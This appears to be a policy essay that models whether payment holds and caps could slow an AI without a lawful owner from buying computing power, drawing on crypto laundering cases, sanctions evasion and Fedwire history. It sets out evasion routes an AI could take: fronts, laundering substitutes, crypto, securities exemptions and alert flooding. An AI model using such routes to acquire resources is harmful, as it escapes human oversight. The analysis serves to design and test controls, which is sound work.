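Exchanges that serve Iran can also keep operating after regulators act against them. In *Treasury Sanctions Crypto Exchanges Funding Iran’s IRGC and Enabling Illicit Finance*, the U.S. Treasury describes a company in the United Arab Emirates that trades as Shelbit Exchange. The local regulator took action against it in January 2025 and again in July 2026, yet it was still in business when the Treasury sanctioned it. The Treasury accuses Iran of laundering billions through exchanges, but the transfers it lists between Shelbit and the Revolutionary Guards total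 only a little over $3 million.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a crypto exchange. This theft made up most of the $2 billion or more that hackers linked to the country stole that year, a record total, according to the Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*.

Most of the money was in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and ether has no issuer that could freeze it. Eleven days after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said the thieves had exchanged 83% of it for bitcoin and spread that over nearly 7,000 addresses. That is an average of more than $100 million a day. By Zhou's count, investigators could still trace 77% of the money, had lost track of 20%, and had frozen 3%, or roughly $40 million.

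This is probably the clearest test of the claim that crypto transfers can safely go without controls because the ledgers are public. Investigators knew within minutes which addresses held the money and could follow most of it for the next week and a half, but could stop very little of it. By contrast, the New York Fed saved most of Bangladesh Bank's money by refusing orders before settlement.

But the thieves had only exchanged one cryptocurrency for another. To spend the money in the ordinary economy, they still had to cash it out through businesses like Huione, which takes longer and involves people who charge for the risk. The first eleven days are therefore evidence of how fast an AI could hide a large sum, but not of how fast it could turn that sum into computing power.

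### What the law requires of issuers and exchanges

The GENIUS Act, the main US law on stablecoins, was passed by Congress in July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027 at the latest. Issuers must hold at least a dollar in cash or other safe, short-term assets for every dollar of tokens. They must identify their customers and report suspicious activity, much as banks do. They must also be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order. American exchanges may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin if that issuer can't or won't obey such orders.

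The Act requires issuers to be able to freeze their stablecoins if they want access to the American market, which weakens Marino and Juels's argument as it applies to the stablecoins most agents use today. But the Act doesn't hold up transfers in general. A lawful order has to specify the tokens or accounts it covers, so the authorities must already know whom they are after. A rule that held every stablecoin transfer above $1 million for two days would probably need new legislation.

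Exchanges have a separate duty, known as the travel rule. Since 2019, FATF's standards have asked countries to make exchanges collect the names of the sender and the recipient and send them with the transfer. In June 2025 FATF revised its wider standard on payments to require institutions to send the payer's name, address and date of birth in a consistent form with cross-border payments above $1,000. Countries have until the end of 2030 to prepare.

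These rules apply to businesses, so they don't cover transfers between two private addresses. They also depend on each country's enforcement, and even the United States has moved both toward and away from stricter controls. FinCEN has prohibited transfers of funds involving MEXC Global, a foreign crypto exchange, but has also withdrawn a proposed change to its own travel rule.

Marino and Juels suggest a more direct control. Platforms that can already freeze funds could ask for evidence of human approval, such as a fingerprint check on a phone, before allowing an unusual transaction. That would slow down an AI without a lawful owner, at least until it found a person to approve its payments. They recognise this problem and want research into how agents might trick people into approving payments without thinking. An AI could also avoid the check by switching to bitcoin, where no platform has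 to approve transactions.

### Crypto on the four measures

The table rates three kinds of crypto on volume, speed, cost and visibility. The speeds cover only the transfer, because the time to convert crypto to ordinary money depends on the off-ramp.

| Measure | Bitcoin and ether | Dollar stablecoins | A7A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Over $100 million a day within crypto after the Bybit theft | At least $507 million in about two months for Iran's central bank | About $90 million a week against USDT before Grinex closed |
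| Speed | Minutes to about an hour | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes |
| Cost | Small fee; the price can fall | Small fee; the issuer may freeze everything | Small fee; the token lost its fixed value and its main exchange |
| Visibility | Public transfers, but no names | Public transfers, and the issuer can act | Public transfers, but Western authorities can't freeze them |

Crypto can easily move more money, and move it faster, than a gate that spreads a $50 million purchase over 16 days would allow. Its network fees are also tiny relative to a payment that large, because they hardly depend on the amount sent. So if sellers accepted crypto as readily as dollars, the fourth premise would fail for any buyer with enough crypto.

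However, an AI would have to earn, steal or receive its $50 million before it could benefit from the speed of crypto transfers, and getting that much is a real obstacle. States and professional thieves moved the large sums in the table, which are far more than agents have spent through the x402 payment system.

### Whether sellers of computing would accept it

Some sellers already accept crypto on a small scale. Besides the services that agents buy through x402, Akash Network, an online marketplace for spare computing power, rents out GPUs for crypto. A supplier on such a marketplace may not know that its customer is an AI, as Marino and Juels point out, and may not care. But a marketplace can rent out only what its members offer, and a buyer who needs 10,000 connected GPUs in one place would have to go to a large provider.

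A large provider has little reason to take $50 million in tokens from a stranger. It pays its staff, taxes and electricity bills in bank money, so it would need its own way to convert the tokens. It would also risk breaking sanctions if the tokens turned out to come from Iran or North Korea. Chip makers and power companies face much the same problems, and a power company also knows exactly where its customer is.

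Iran's behaviour supports this. It has bought at least half a billion dollars in USDT but still pays for goods through the bank accounts of shell companies. In *Treasury Dismantles Iranian Regime’s Global Clandestine Currency Networks* (2026), the U.S. Treasury describes Alps International, a Dubai exchange house that produces invoices on a shell company's letterhead and then arranges payments through that company's account. It handled hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions in 2026. Iran would have little need for these arrangements if its suppliers were happy to take USDT.

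For now, the off-ramp is probably the real limit on large purchases. A gate could also work there, because a large payout in dollars is an ordinary bank payment. But the buyer could use an off-ramp in a country without a gate, or withdraw the money through several front companies in amounts below the threshold.

This would change if large sellers began to accept stablecoins. The seller, rather than the buyer, would then convert the tokens into dollars, usually after delivering the servers or switching on the GPUs. As with supplier credit, a gate would act too late to delay the buyer. Some sellers might respond by refusing tokens or charging more for them, but others might keep the tokens and use them to pay their own suppliers.

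An AI without a lawful owner would gain the most from such a change, because it can hold a wallet's private key but not a bank account. A front company would gain less, since it can already pay by wire, although it could use crypto to hide who funded it. A company that buys openly might welcome a way to pay at once instead of waiting for the hold to end. Its suppliers, and any regulator that asked them, would know who it was.

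## How much slower a gate would make acquisition

A gate could slow a buyer's purchases but not prevent them, because the buyer could send some of its money by hawala, through a foreign bank or in stablecoins. A small model gives a rough estimate of the delay.

Suppose an AI, or the company it works through, owns computers and other resources that earn money. It spends everything it earns on more resources, and each dollar it spends adds a dollar's worth. Without a gate, its resources grow exponentially, like savings that earn compound interest. All the numbers are illustrative except those with a named source. The symbols are:

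- W is the value of the resources in use.
- g is the rate at which W grows each week without a gate.
- t is the number of days between one reinvestment and the next. (In the gate's rule, it stood for the time now.)
- d is the length of the hold in days.
- C is the weekly cap for one beneficial owner, and n is the number of owners the buyer appears to have.
- F is the most the buyer can spend through the gate in a week, so F = nC.
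- L is the most a substitute route can take in each week, and φ is the share its operators keep as a fee.

### A hold

Suppose each reinvestment multiplies the buyer's money by 1 + r. This happens every t days, so the daily growth rate is ln(1 + r)/t, where ln is the natural logarithm. A hold makes each round last t + d days, which lowers the rate to ln(1 + r)/(t + d). Dividing the second rate by the first gives the share of its growth rate that the buyer keeps:

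t/(t + d)

The profit on each round, r, cancels out. Only the length of the cycle and the length of the hold matter.

| Time between reinvestments | Growth rate kept with a 3-day hold | Growth rate kept with a 28-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 25% | 3% |
| 7 days | 70% | 20% |
| 30 days | 91% | 52% |
| 365 days | 99% | 93% |

A three-day hold therefore slows fast trading far more than construction, because somebody who builds a data centre and waits a year for it to earn back its cost would hardly notice the delay. The 25% figure for fast trading probably overstates the effect, since a trader that buys and sells through a single broker may not need a large bank transfer until it withdraws its profits.

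The 28-day column is plausible. In September 2025, a senior executive at the Russian metals producer Nornickel said Chinese banks were still delaying payments for Russian goods by up to four weeks, according to Reuters' *Russian Exporters Suffer Continuing Chinese Payment Delays* (2025).

Delays like these didn't stop Russia's trade. Alex Isakov of Bloomberg Economics told the South China Morning Post that exporters had to wait longer for their money and importers had to pay further in advance, which amounted to forced lending. A buyer with spare cash could likewise respond to a hold by ordering early. At $50 million a week, a three-day hold would tie up about $21 million at any time, but after the first three days the servers would arrive as fast as before. The formula therefore applies to a buyer with no spare cash and no credit.

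### A cap

To grow at rate g, the buyer has to spend gW a week. It can do this until gW reaches F, at W = F/g. After that it can add only F a week, so growth becomes linear.

Let g be 10% a week and F be $50 million. The change comes at $50 million/0.10 = $500 million. Going from there to $5 billion takes:

- without a cap, ln(5,000/500)/0.10 = 23 weeks
- with the cap, (5,000 − 500)/50 = 90 weeks

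The cap adds 67 weeks only because the buyer was growing so fast. At 10% a week, its resources would grow about 180-fold in a year. A buyer growing at 1% a week wouldn't reach the cap until it had $5 billion, so the cap wouldn't slow it at all over this range. Supporters of a gate would presumably want it to slow fast-growing buyers without affecting slow-growing ones.

The delay also shrinks if something else already limits the buyer. Suppose chip makers could deliver only $100 million of equipment a week. The same growth would then take 47 weeks without a gate, and the cap would add 43 weeks instead of 67.

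The money the buyer can't spend is a less obvious problem. During the 90 weeks, the buyer earns an average of $275 million a week and spends $50 million a week. By the end it has about $20 billion in the bank, four times the value of its resources. If the gate broke down or a government lifted the cap, the buyer could try to spend all of it at once.

### A substitute route

Now add a route that takes in $100 million a week and charges 10%. The steps are:

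1. The route delivers $90 million a week after the fee. With the $50 million that passes the gate, the buyer can spend $140 million a week.
2. Growth stays exponential until W reaches $140 million/0.10 = $1.4 billion. Getting there from $500 million takes ln(1,400/500)/0.10 = 10.3 weeks.
3. The remaining $3.6 billion, at $140 million a week, takes 25.7 weeks.
4. The total is 36 weeks.

The second step leaves out the fee on money sent through the route before growth becomes linear. Including that fee adds less than half a week. The substitute route cuts the delay from 67 weeks to 13.

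### Splitting purchases among owners

Suppose the buyer already has $1 billion to spend, and the cap is $10 million a week for each beneficial owner. With n owners, spending it all takes 100/n weeks, which is 100 weeks for one owner but only five for 20 if nobody realises they are fronts for the same buyer.

Both plans need 100 owner-weeks of spending. If investigators had an independent 1% chance of catching each front each week, the chance of catching nobody would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, under either plan. Splitting would then be 20 times as fast at the same risk. In practice it is probably riskier, because the buyer has to recruit more people, and one supplier might notice 20 new customers ordering the same servers.

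Criminals already obtain identities in large numbers. According to the U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026), one person working for a Chinese laundering network can operate dozens of accounts at several banks under different fake identities. The Washington Times (2025) reported that students may also lend their accounts for a fee.

The sums are much smaller than the model requires, though. The Treasury describes three people arrested in February 2025 for allegedly setting up shell companies that laundered more than $13 million in total. Each of the 20 fronts would have to spend almost that much every week and look like a business with a reason to spend it. Shell companies with convincing accounts and directors would be more useful here than student bank accounts.

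A cap can also help create a market for evading it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that US drug enforcement officials and others attribute part of the Chinese networks' business to China's yearly limit on currency exchange.

### Documented capacities and fees

Documented fees range from 0.3% to 20% or more. A7, the sanctioned Russian payments company, advertised the lowest fee in Kommersant in 2026, offering 0.3% plus VAT and saying that payments to China took four hours on average. In two American cases in the Treasury's assessment, launderers kept about 20% or more of the money from fraud or extortion.

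Most of the other figures come from Russia's trade with China. Fees there peaked at 12% in 2024, according to *China Track bank netting system shields Russia China trade from Western eyes*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Large companies could then use China Track, in which sanctioned Russian banks offset importers' payments against exporters'. It cost about 1% for imports and 0.5% for exports. A Russian business lobby estimated in Vedomosti (2026) that by September 2026, payment agents, who pay foreign suppliers on a Russian company's behalf, charged 2.5–5%, and an ordinary bank payment cost 1.5–3.5%.

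Capacity varies far more. The single laundering network that FATF described moved about $16 million a week, and traders exchanged about $90 million a week between A7A5 and USDT. Chinese-language crypto-laundering networks together handled $16.1 billion in 2025, or about $308 million a week, according to Chainalysis figures in Security Boulevard's *Fast-Growing Chinese Crime Networks Launder 20% of Illicit Crypto* (2026). TRM Labs put the total for such networks at over $100 billion, according to a Senate Banking Committee document. The sixfold gap suggests that the two tracing companies are counting different things.

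A7 claims more than Chainalysis found for all the Chinese networks together. Re: Russia reports that A7's owner, Ilan Shor, told Vladimir Putin that $89 billion had moved through cryptocurrencies in ten months of 2025, or about $2 billion a week. www1.ru's *Defying Sanctions* (2025) gives A7's total as 7.5 trillion roubles for the first half of the year. At about 84 roubles to the dollar, the two totals are the same, so one of the reports probably has the wrong period.

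A new customer could use only part of this capacity. Chainalysis counted nearly 1,800 active wallets in the Chinese-language networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). The average wallet therefore handled about $170,000 a week. At that rate, sending even $16 million a week would take more than 90 wallets.

The table shows how many weeks it takes to grow from $500 million to $5 billion with a cap of $10 million per owner, a 10% fee and g at 10% a week. Without a gate it takes 23 weeks.

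| Apparent owners | No substitute | $16 million a week | $90 million a week | $308 million a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 184 | 52 | 27 |
| 5 | 90 | 70 | 38 | 25 |
| 20 | 29 | 28 | 25 | 23 |

The fee hardly matters. Changing it to 0.3% or 20% moves each figure in the five-owner row by less than three weeks, because even a 20% fee leaves 80 cents of every dollar. The word "dearer" in the fourth premise therefore adds very little for a buyer growing this fast.

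The time needed depends on the total that gets through each week, nC + (1 − φ)L. Over these ranges, the number of owners and the capacity of the substitute matter about equally, since either can bring 450 weeks down to fewer than 30. So a government gains little by fixing only one of them. For example, if the substitute carries $308 million a week, exposing four of five false owners adds less than two weeks.

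The capacity open to a single buyer is the more uncertain of the two. The documented totals range from $16 million to about $2 billion a week, and nobody has measured how much of that a newcomer could use.

The top left figure, 450 weeks, is for a company that names its true owner and uses no substitute. The rule would therefore slow an honest company far more than an AI with 20 convincing fronts.

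### Learning by the buyer, and reactions to it

The model keeps L fixed, but substitutes tend to grow. Black U, a kind of crypto-laundering service, handled its first $1 billion in 236 days (Kim, 2026, *Chinese-Language Networks Now Drive 20% of Crypto Money Laundering*). If it grew steadily from nothing, its weekly capacity rose by about $1.8 million each week. If a buyer with five apparent owners had sole use of a route that grew from zero at that rate, the buyer would reach $5 billion in about 49 weeks instead of 90, ignoring fees.

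Russian companies also changed payment routes quickly. Middlemen's share of cross-border payments rose from under 20% to as much as 80% within a few months in 2024, after the United States put more pressure on foreign banks, according to Russia Matters' *The Rise of Russia's Foreign Trade Middlemen*. The shift came later at Tochka Bank, which serves smaller companies. Payments through agents rose from 15% of its clients' currency transfers in January 2025 to 60% that December, while fees fell from as much as 5–10% to 2% or less, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Finmarket (2026) attributes the lower fees to competition between agents, but adds that paperwork and checks on intermediaries now cost more. The lobby estimates that such checks still delay one deal in three.

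These routes also have limits that the fees don't show. Re: Russia's *Malignant Growth* (2025) argues that offsetting payments can keep trade going but can't support foreign credit or investment. An AI that depended on such a route might have to do without supplier credit and pay for everything in advance.

Defenders can react as well. In July 2024, about 80% of Russian payments to China were being returned, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Some 80% of Russian payments to China returned amid increasing Western pressure* (2024). A year later, fear of US sanctions led banks in Kyrgyzstan to tighten their rules on Russian transactions. Processing times rose, fees doubled and some transfers stopped, according to The Moscow Times' *Kyrgyz Banks Tighten Restrictions on Russian Transactions Amid U.S. Sanctions Pressure* (2025).

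A7A5 was hit harder than that. After the American sanctions of August 2025, its transaction volumes fell from peaks of about $1.5 billion to about $500 million, according to Elliptic figures in Crypto Breaking (2026). In the model, cutting a $90 million route to a third of its size raises the five-owner figure from 38 weeks to 59. So sustained pressure on substitutes can restore much of the delay.

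The delay from closing a payment route often doesn't last. Kim reports that action against Huione was disruptive but that its vendors moved to other platforms. For large Russian companies, the worst of the payment trouble with China seems to have lasted about a year, since China Track was working by April 2025. A government would have to keep finding and closing new routes for as long as it wanted the delay to last.

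### What the extra weeks are worth

Delay is useful only if somebody acts in time because of it. Let A be the number of weeks that others need to notice the buyer and stop it. In the example without a substitute, the gate changes the outcome only if A is between 23 and 90. At 10 weeks they would have stopped the buyer without the gate, and at 100 they are too late even with it. The $100 million substitute narrows the useful range to 23 to 36 weeks.

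Past responses give some idea of A. Fortune (2026) dates the launch of A7A5 to February 2025. American sanctions followed in August, about 26 weeks later, which is inside the narrower range. The EU's ban on transactions took about 39 weeks, just outside it. Garantex kept operating for almost three years after the United States first sanctioned it, and no version of the five-owner gate would have caused a delay that long. These targets were all fairly conspicuous, and an AI behind a consultancy with tidy accounts would probably take longer to find.

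A gate might help more by reducing A. If every held transfer were logged to show who was buying what, someone comparing the records each week might notice a fast-growing buyer long before it reached $5 billion. Cutting A from 100 weeks to 30 would make even the leaky gate sufficient. But a reporting rule without any hold or cap could provide some of this benefit too.

Noticing is also only part of A. The person who notices needs the authority and legal grounds to stop the buyer, and a company that buys servers with its own money may not have broken any law. A cloud provider can cut off a customer within a day if its contract allows it, but if a legislature had to pass a new law first, that could easily take all 67 weeks.

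## The cost to ordinary payments and the power a gate creates

A gate that slows an AI's purchases must also check or delay a great many payments that have nothing to do with AI. The fifth premise is that everyone else can tolerate the effects. Some payments arrive late or need a phone call, and whoever runs the gate has the political power to stop any large transfer in the country.

### How many alerts would be wrong

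Suppose a gate checks all 886,695 transfers that Fedwire handles on an average day. Ten of them are purchases that the gate's designers want to stop, and the gate catches nine. If it also flags 1% of the other transfers, staff have about 8,900 alerts to review, and only about one in a thousand is for a purchase the gate was meant to stop. At 20 minutes per alert, the reviews would take about 370 people a full working day, and each person would see a real target about once every two months.

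| Transfers checked each day | Innocent transfers flagged | False alarms a day | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 886,695 | 1% | about 8,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All 886,695 | 0.1% | about 890 | 1 in 100 |
| 89,000 above $1 million | 1% | about 890 | 1 in 100 |
| 89,000 above $1 million | 0.1% | about 89 | 1 in 11 |

The ten targets are hypothetical. On many days the true number could be zero, and then every alert would be false. Catching nine out of ten while flagging only 1% is also optimistic, since the models in Project Hertha's simulation found at most 49% of illicit accounts when they flagged 1% of all accounts.

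Sanctions screening has a poor record too. The European Commission (2022) reported that payment providers rejected 9.4% of cross-border instant payments in euros because of inefficient screening, and that 99.8% of those rejections were wrong. The Commission was promoting a law to fix the problem when it reported these figures. The same rejection rate on Fedwire would stop about 83,000 transfers a day. Fedwire's rate would probably be lower, because banks have only seconds to screen an instant payment and have to reject some that they could otherwise investigate.

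Many false alarms come from free text that software can read in more than one way. Swift's example is the word "Cuba" in the recipient field. The alarm set off by "Jupiter" in the Bangladesh Bank orders was a lucky error of the same kind.

JD Supra's *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening* quotes EU lawmakers as accepting in the regulation that "the large majority" of flagged transactions turn out not to involve anyone under sanctions. A banking task force looked for ways to reduce these false alerts, but its initial analysis found that better procedures inside the banks would not be enough, according to a note from the European Central Bank (2022). The European Commission's *Payments* therefore proposed that banks check their own customers against the sanctions lists at least once a day, instead of screening every payment.

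A gate could work the same way, with buyers approved in advance, which would spare honest companies most of the delay. But an AI's front company would pass a daily check as easily as any other company.

AI could take over some of the reviewing. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) screened 12,200 invented customers against the British and EU sanctions lists and gave the alerts to three language models that banks can run on their own computers. A simple rule based on dates of birth sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to a human investigator, while the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9.

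However, the models also cleared about 2% of the sanctioned people they should have caught. The planned analysis suggested that the rule was about equally unsafe, but Huyut then found that he had given 21 of the invented customers the wrong kind of birth date. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody whose name had raised an alert, while the models still missed 1.6% to 2.2%. None of the invented customers was trying to fool the models, whereas an AI buying servers through a front company might be.

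A hold avoids false alarms by delaying every transfer that meets the threshold. With a $1 million threshold, it would delay about 89,000 transfers totaling roughly $4.5 trillion each day, so a two-day hold would keep about $9 trillion waiting at any time. It would also make overnight lending impossible, because a bank that borrowed on Monday and had to repay on Tuesday wouldn't receive the money until Wednesday.

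### Why one late payment delays others

Banks fund outgoing transfers partly with payments they receive the same day. *Liquidity Effects of the Events of September 11, 2001* (McAndrews and Potter, 2002) reports that in August 2001 banks sent more than $1.6 trillion a day over Fedwire while holding only about $15 billion in their Federal Reserve accounts. Each dollar in those accounts therefore moved more than 100 times a day on average.

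McAndrews and Potter illustrate the danger with three banks that can't overdraw their accounts. Bank A starts the day with $50, Bank B with $50 and Bank C with nothing. A pays B $50, B pays C $75, and C pays A $50. If a gate holds B's payment, C has no money to pay A, although nobody suspects C of anything. B ends the day with $100 and the other two with nothing.

They describe the general case with an equation (the letters here are different from theirs):

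P = k + mR

Suppose a bank sends P dollars in some period and receives R dollars. It would send k dollars even if it received nothing, and it sends m more dollars for each dollar it receives, so P = k + mR. If two identical banks pay only each other, P equals R, so P = k/(1 − m).

McAndrews and Potter used minute-by-minute records of twenty large banks to estimate m at 0.765 in normal times and 0.199 on 13 September 2001. With those values, payments in the two-bank case would fall from about 4.3k to 1.2k. Real payments didn't fall that far, because the Federal Reserve supplied enough money to raise k.

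### Three failures and what they cost

The nearest thing to a gate in Fedwire's history came in 1985 and lasted about 90 minutes. The Bank of New York handled trades in US Treasury securities for Wall Street brokers. Money left its account at the New York Fed when securities arrived from sellers, and returned when the bank delivered them to buyers. *Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015) recounts that on 21 November a fault in new software stopped the bank from passing securities on. They kept arriving, and by 8:30 p.m. the bank's overdraft was nearly $30 billion. The New York Fed kept Fedwire open into the night and then lent the bank $22.6 billion, one and a half times the bank's total assets.

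The next morning the overdraft began to grow again, so the New York Fed stopped accepting securities for the bank's account. The New York Fed's president, Gerald Corrigan, later told Congress that some other firms became less willing and less able to transfer securities to each other. This happened even though few people knew about the stoppage for the first hour.

Ennis and Price are not sure that the loan was a good idea, because banks that expect a rescue have less reason to pay for reliable systems. They also doubt that the failure harmed outsiders, since everyone affected had chosen to do business in that market and could have demanded better safeguards. That argument would be weaker for a compulsory gate, because no bank could choose a more reliable one. Banks would also expect the Federal Reserve to lend to them whenever its own gate held up money by mistake.

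The attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged banks' offices and phone lines in Lower Manhattan, but Fedwire itself kept working. Its transfers fell from 436,312 on the 10th to 249,472 on the 11th. Some banks had backup systems running but had trouble connecting them to Fedwire, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Federal Reserve's Response to the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*. With a gate, each bank would also need a backup connection to the gate.

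The value of payments returned to normal the next day, but only because the Federal Reserve supplied far more money. It lent banks about $45 billion on 12 September, compared with about $200 million on a normal day, and waived its overdraft fees. Banks' balances rose from $13 billion to $121 billion by the 14th, when each dollar moved about 18 times instead of more than 100.

On 24 February 2021, the Federal Reserve accidentally started an automated maintenance process during business hours, causing outages in all 14 of its payment services (Banking Dive, 2021). Fedwire was down from about 12:40 p.m. to 3:15 p.m. (Associated Press, 2021). Several crypto exchanges, including Coinbase and Kraken, also had delays, which shows that alternatives to banks can still depend on them. Neither report describes any lasting damage, and a similar outage of about three hours in April 2019 also seems to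 have caused little trouble.

So the payment system can survive a stop of a few hours. A two-day hold is much longer, but it would come with notice, whereas all three failures were surprises. A company could submit its payment orders two days early, except for payments it hadn't foreseen, which are often urgent.

### How much slack banks have now

The figures from 2001 overstate the danger today. The Federal Reserve's asset purchases after 2008 left banks with far larger balances, and the ratio of daily payments to balances has fallen about a hundredfold. In 2018 banks sent about $2.8 trillion a day and held around $2 trillion in balances.

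Even so, one large bank's failure to send payments could cause serious trouble. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) used Fedwire records from 2018 to simulate a cyberattack that stops one of the five most active banks from sending payments for a day. The bank still receives payments, which drains reserves from the others. They count another bank as impaired if it ends the day with reserves well below their usual level. Only about 6% of banks were impaired, but they included some of the largest. The published version (2022) estimates that the attack would impair 31% of the network on average, down from 38% in the revised draft.

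If other banks held back their own payments in response, the total left unpaid could exceed two and a half times daily US GDP. In the draft, the average shortfall across the system was $122 billion on the first day and $1 trillion by the fifth.

A gate that held 1% of Fedwire's payments by mistake would delay about $46 billion a day, more than a third of that first-day shortfall. The harm would probably be smaller than this suggests, because the false alarms would be spread over many banks. A bank with an outgoing payment held might also have an incoming one held, and the two would partly cancel. But transfers above $100 million average nearly $400 million each, and a single false alarm on one of those could leave a small bank short.

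A real attack did less damage than the simulated one. In *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) studied an attack that took a technology supplier to banks offline for several days. Backup plans at the banks and the supplier reduced the effect on payments by more than half, but banks that didn't use the supplier still ran short of money. According to Kotidis and Schreft's working paper, *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022), those with enough reserves spent them. Of the rest, smaller banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve and larger ones borrowed from other banks. This kept the problem from spreading further. A gate that held loans between banks would have removed one of these remedies.

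### Which payments to exempt

Exempting certain kinds of payment would prevent much of this harm, but every exemption is also a way around the gate.

| Exempt payments | What the exemption protects | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' own payments to each other | Overnight loans and the daily settling of debts between banks | A bank's own purchases, and customers' payments that it labels as its own |
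| Payments to and from governments | Taxes, benefits and interest on public debt | Public money for AI projects |
| Payments for securities | Trades and loans that have to settle on the agreed day | Takeovers of companies that already own servers |

The exemption for banks seems hard to do without. It would have to cover overnight loans and the payments that let CHIPS net its members' debts. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if a netting system like CHIPS failed and its payments moved to Fedwire, banks would have to process additional payments worth about three times their reserves.

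The exemption's wording would matter a lot. In 2016 the thieves sent their orders in the name of a central bank, so an exemption based only on the sender would have let all 35 through. If the exemption had also required the final recipient to be a bank, the orders to private individuals would have gone to the gate. Someone would still have to label each payment, which adds another attestation.

Governments need an exemption from the hold so they can pay quickly, and the US Treasury sends its money over the same system. The exemption makes little difference to an AI without a lawful owner. It matters much more for a company that builds AI under a government contract, because the company's funding would arrive without a hold. The company's purchases would still have to pass the gate, unless the government bought the servers and gave them to the company.

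The exemption for securities may be the most useful one to an evader. A company that wanted $3 billion of GPUs could buy the shares of a data-centre business that already had them. It could also buy Treasury bonds and give them to a supplier instead of cash. Both methods leave records, and a takeover of that size takes months, but the gate would not classify either as a purchase of computing power.

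With all three exemptions, the gate would mostly check payments by companies and people for goods, services and property. Fedwire's total value in 2020 was about 40 times US GDP, so a year of final spending equals only 2.5% of it. Sales between companies add more, but the exemptions would probably still cover over nine-tenths of the value. Delays to the remaining payments would matter less to other banks, because a late payment for servers doesn't usually stop the seller's bank from paying anyone else.

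This makes the fifth premise much more plausible but the third less so. A government could partly make up for this by auditing what exempt payers bought, but the audit would come after settlement and would not delay any payments.

### The gate as a target

A system that can stop every large payment would be worth attacking. Banks had already told the Treasury in 2026 that advanced AI models could endanger the Federal Reserve's payment systems. Mueller reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, met the heads of the most important banks in April to discuss Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic. An executive order later set up a voluntary review of advanced models and put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for cyber threats.

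The designers would have to decide what happens if the gate breaks. If payments stop until someone repairs it, anyone who can crash the gate can stop the country's large payments. If payments go through unchecked, crashing the gate is a way to get past it. The designers could limit the damage by running several independent copies of the gate and requiring most of them to agree, or by allowing payments only to recipients the sender has paid before while the gate is down. An AI with a front company could get around the restriction on recipients by making a small purchase from each supplier in advance.

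An attacker could also exploit the gate without breaking into it. It could send thousands of suspicious-looking payments to overwhelm the reviewers with alerts, then make the purchase it wanted. Or it could make a rival's payments look suspicious so that they were held up at the gate.

Eisenbach and colleagues point out that attackers can choose when to strike. In their draft, an attack on the worst seasonal days did about 11% more damage than one on a typical day, and knowing the worst date for a particular bank added another 38%. A simulated attack on a service provider used by several large and medium-sized banks impaired an average of 60% of banks by assets. If most banks bought their proof software from the same company, that company would be a similar target.

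Formal verification would help with some of these problems, but it would not have prevented the 2021 outage, in which the maintenance process may have run exactly as written but at the wrong time.

### Who could order it

For Fedwire, the simplest route is probably for the Federal Reserve Board to amend Regulation J, the rule that sets the legal terms for Fedwire transfers, after asking for public comment. The Board could present a short hold as a measure against fraud and cyberattacks, which is close to its ordinary work. A weekly cap on AI companies' spending is harder to present that way, and a court might decide that it requires a new law from Congress.

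The president can act faster under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most US financial sanctions. The act applies to emergencies that come largely from abroad and lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. It would cover a foreign front company, but not obviously a company in Ohio that buys servers from a seller in Texas. Nobody has tested whether an AI without an owner counts as foreign.

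The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the Treasury demand records and reports from banks. The Treasury could probably use it to make banks report large purchases of computing, but a reporting rule would not put those payments on hold.

Saravalle argues in *Recasting Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering* that American sanctions and money-laundering rules are best seen as permanent regulation of banks all over the world, not just as a way to bargain with foreign governments. A government can negotiate a ceasefire with Russia, but it may have nobody to negotiate with over threats from hackers. Permanent regulation would also be a good description of a gate, because nobody expects to bargain with an AI.

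Saravalle is responding to the legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory that a country can't regulate finance beyond its borders because capital moves elsewhere. He argues that banks can't leave the dollar system even if they move their offices. The evidence on substitution suggests that both are partly right. Banks in third countries turned away Russian customers to protect their dollar accounts, but German firms appear to have sent money around sanctions that only the EU had imposed.

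Belgium and the EU would have authority over a gate at Swift, since Swift is a Belgian company. EU sanctions require the agreement of every member state and name the people or organisations they apply to, so a check on everybody's large payments would more likely need an ordinary EU law, like the one on instant payments. Such laws take years to pass. The United States might get Swift to act sooner by threatening it, as it did over Iran in 2018.

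EU law might also be an obstacle to leaving the decision to a machine. Huyut notes that from July 2027, a bank in the EU may use AI or other automated processes to refuse a customer only if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, and the customer can ask for an explanation and challenge it. That rule covers customer relationships, not single payments, but it requires human involvement, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro would rather trust a machine than an official.

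### What else a government could do with it

The usual American warning about power over payments is Operation Choke Point, which the Justice Department ran from 2013 to 2017. Its stated aim was to fight fraud by investigating the banks and payment processors that served fraudulent merchants. Critics said it also pushed banks to drop lawful businesses that officials disliked, such as payday lenders and gun dealers. No law banned those businesses from having accounts, but such pressure can work without one, because a bank under investigation has good reason to drop a customer who brings in little money.

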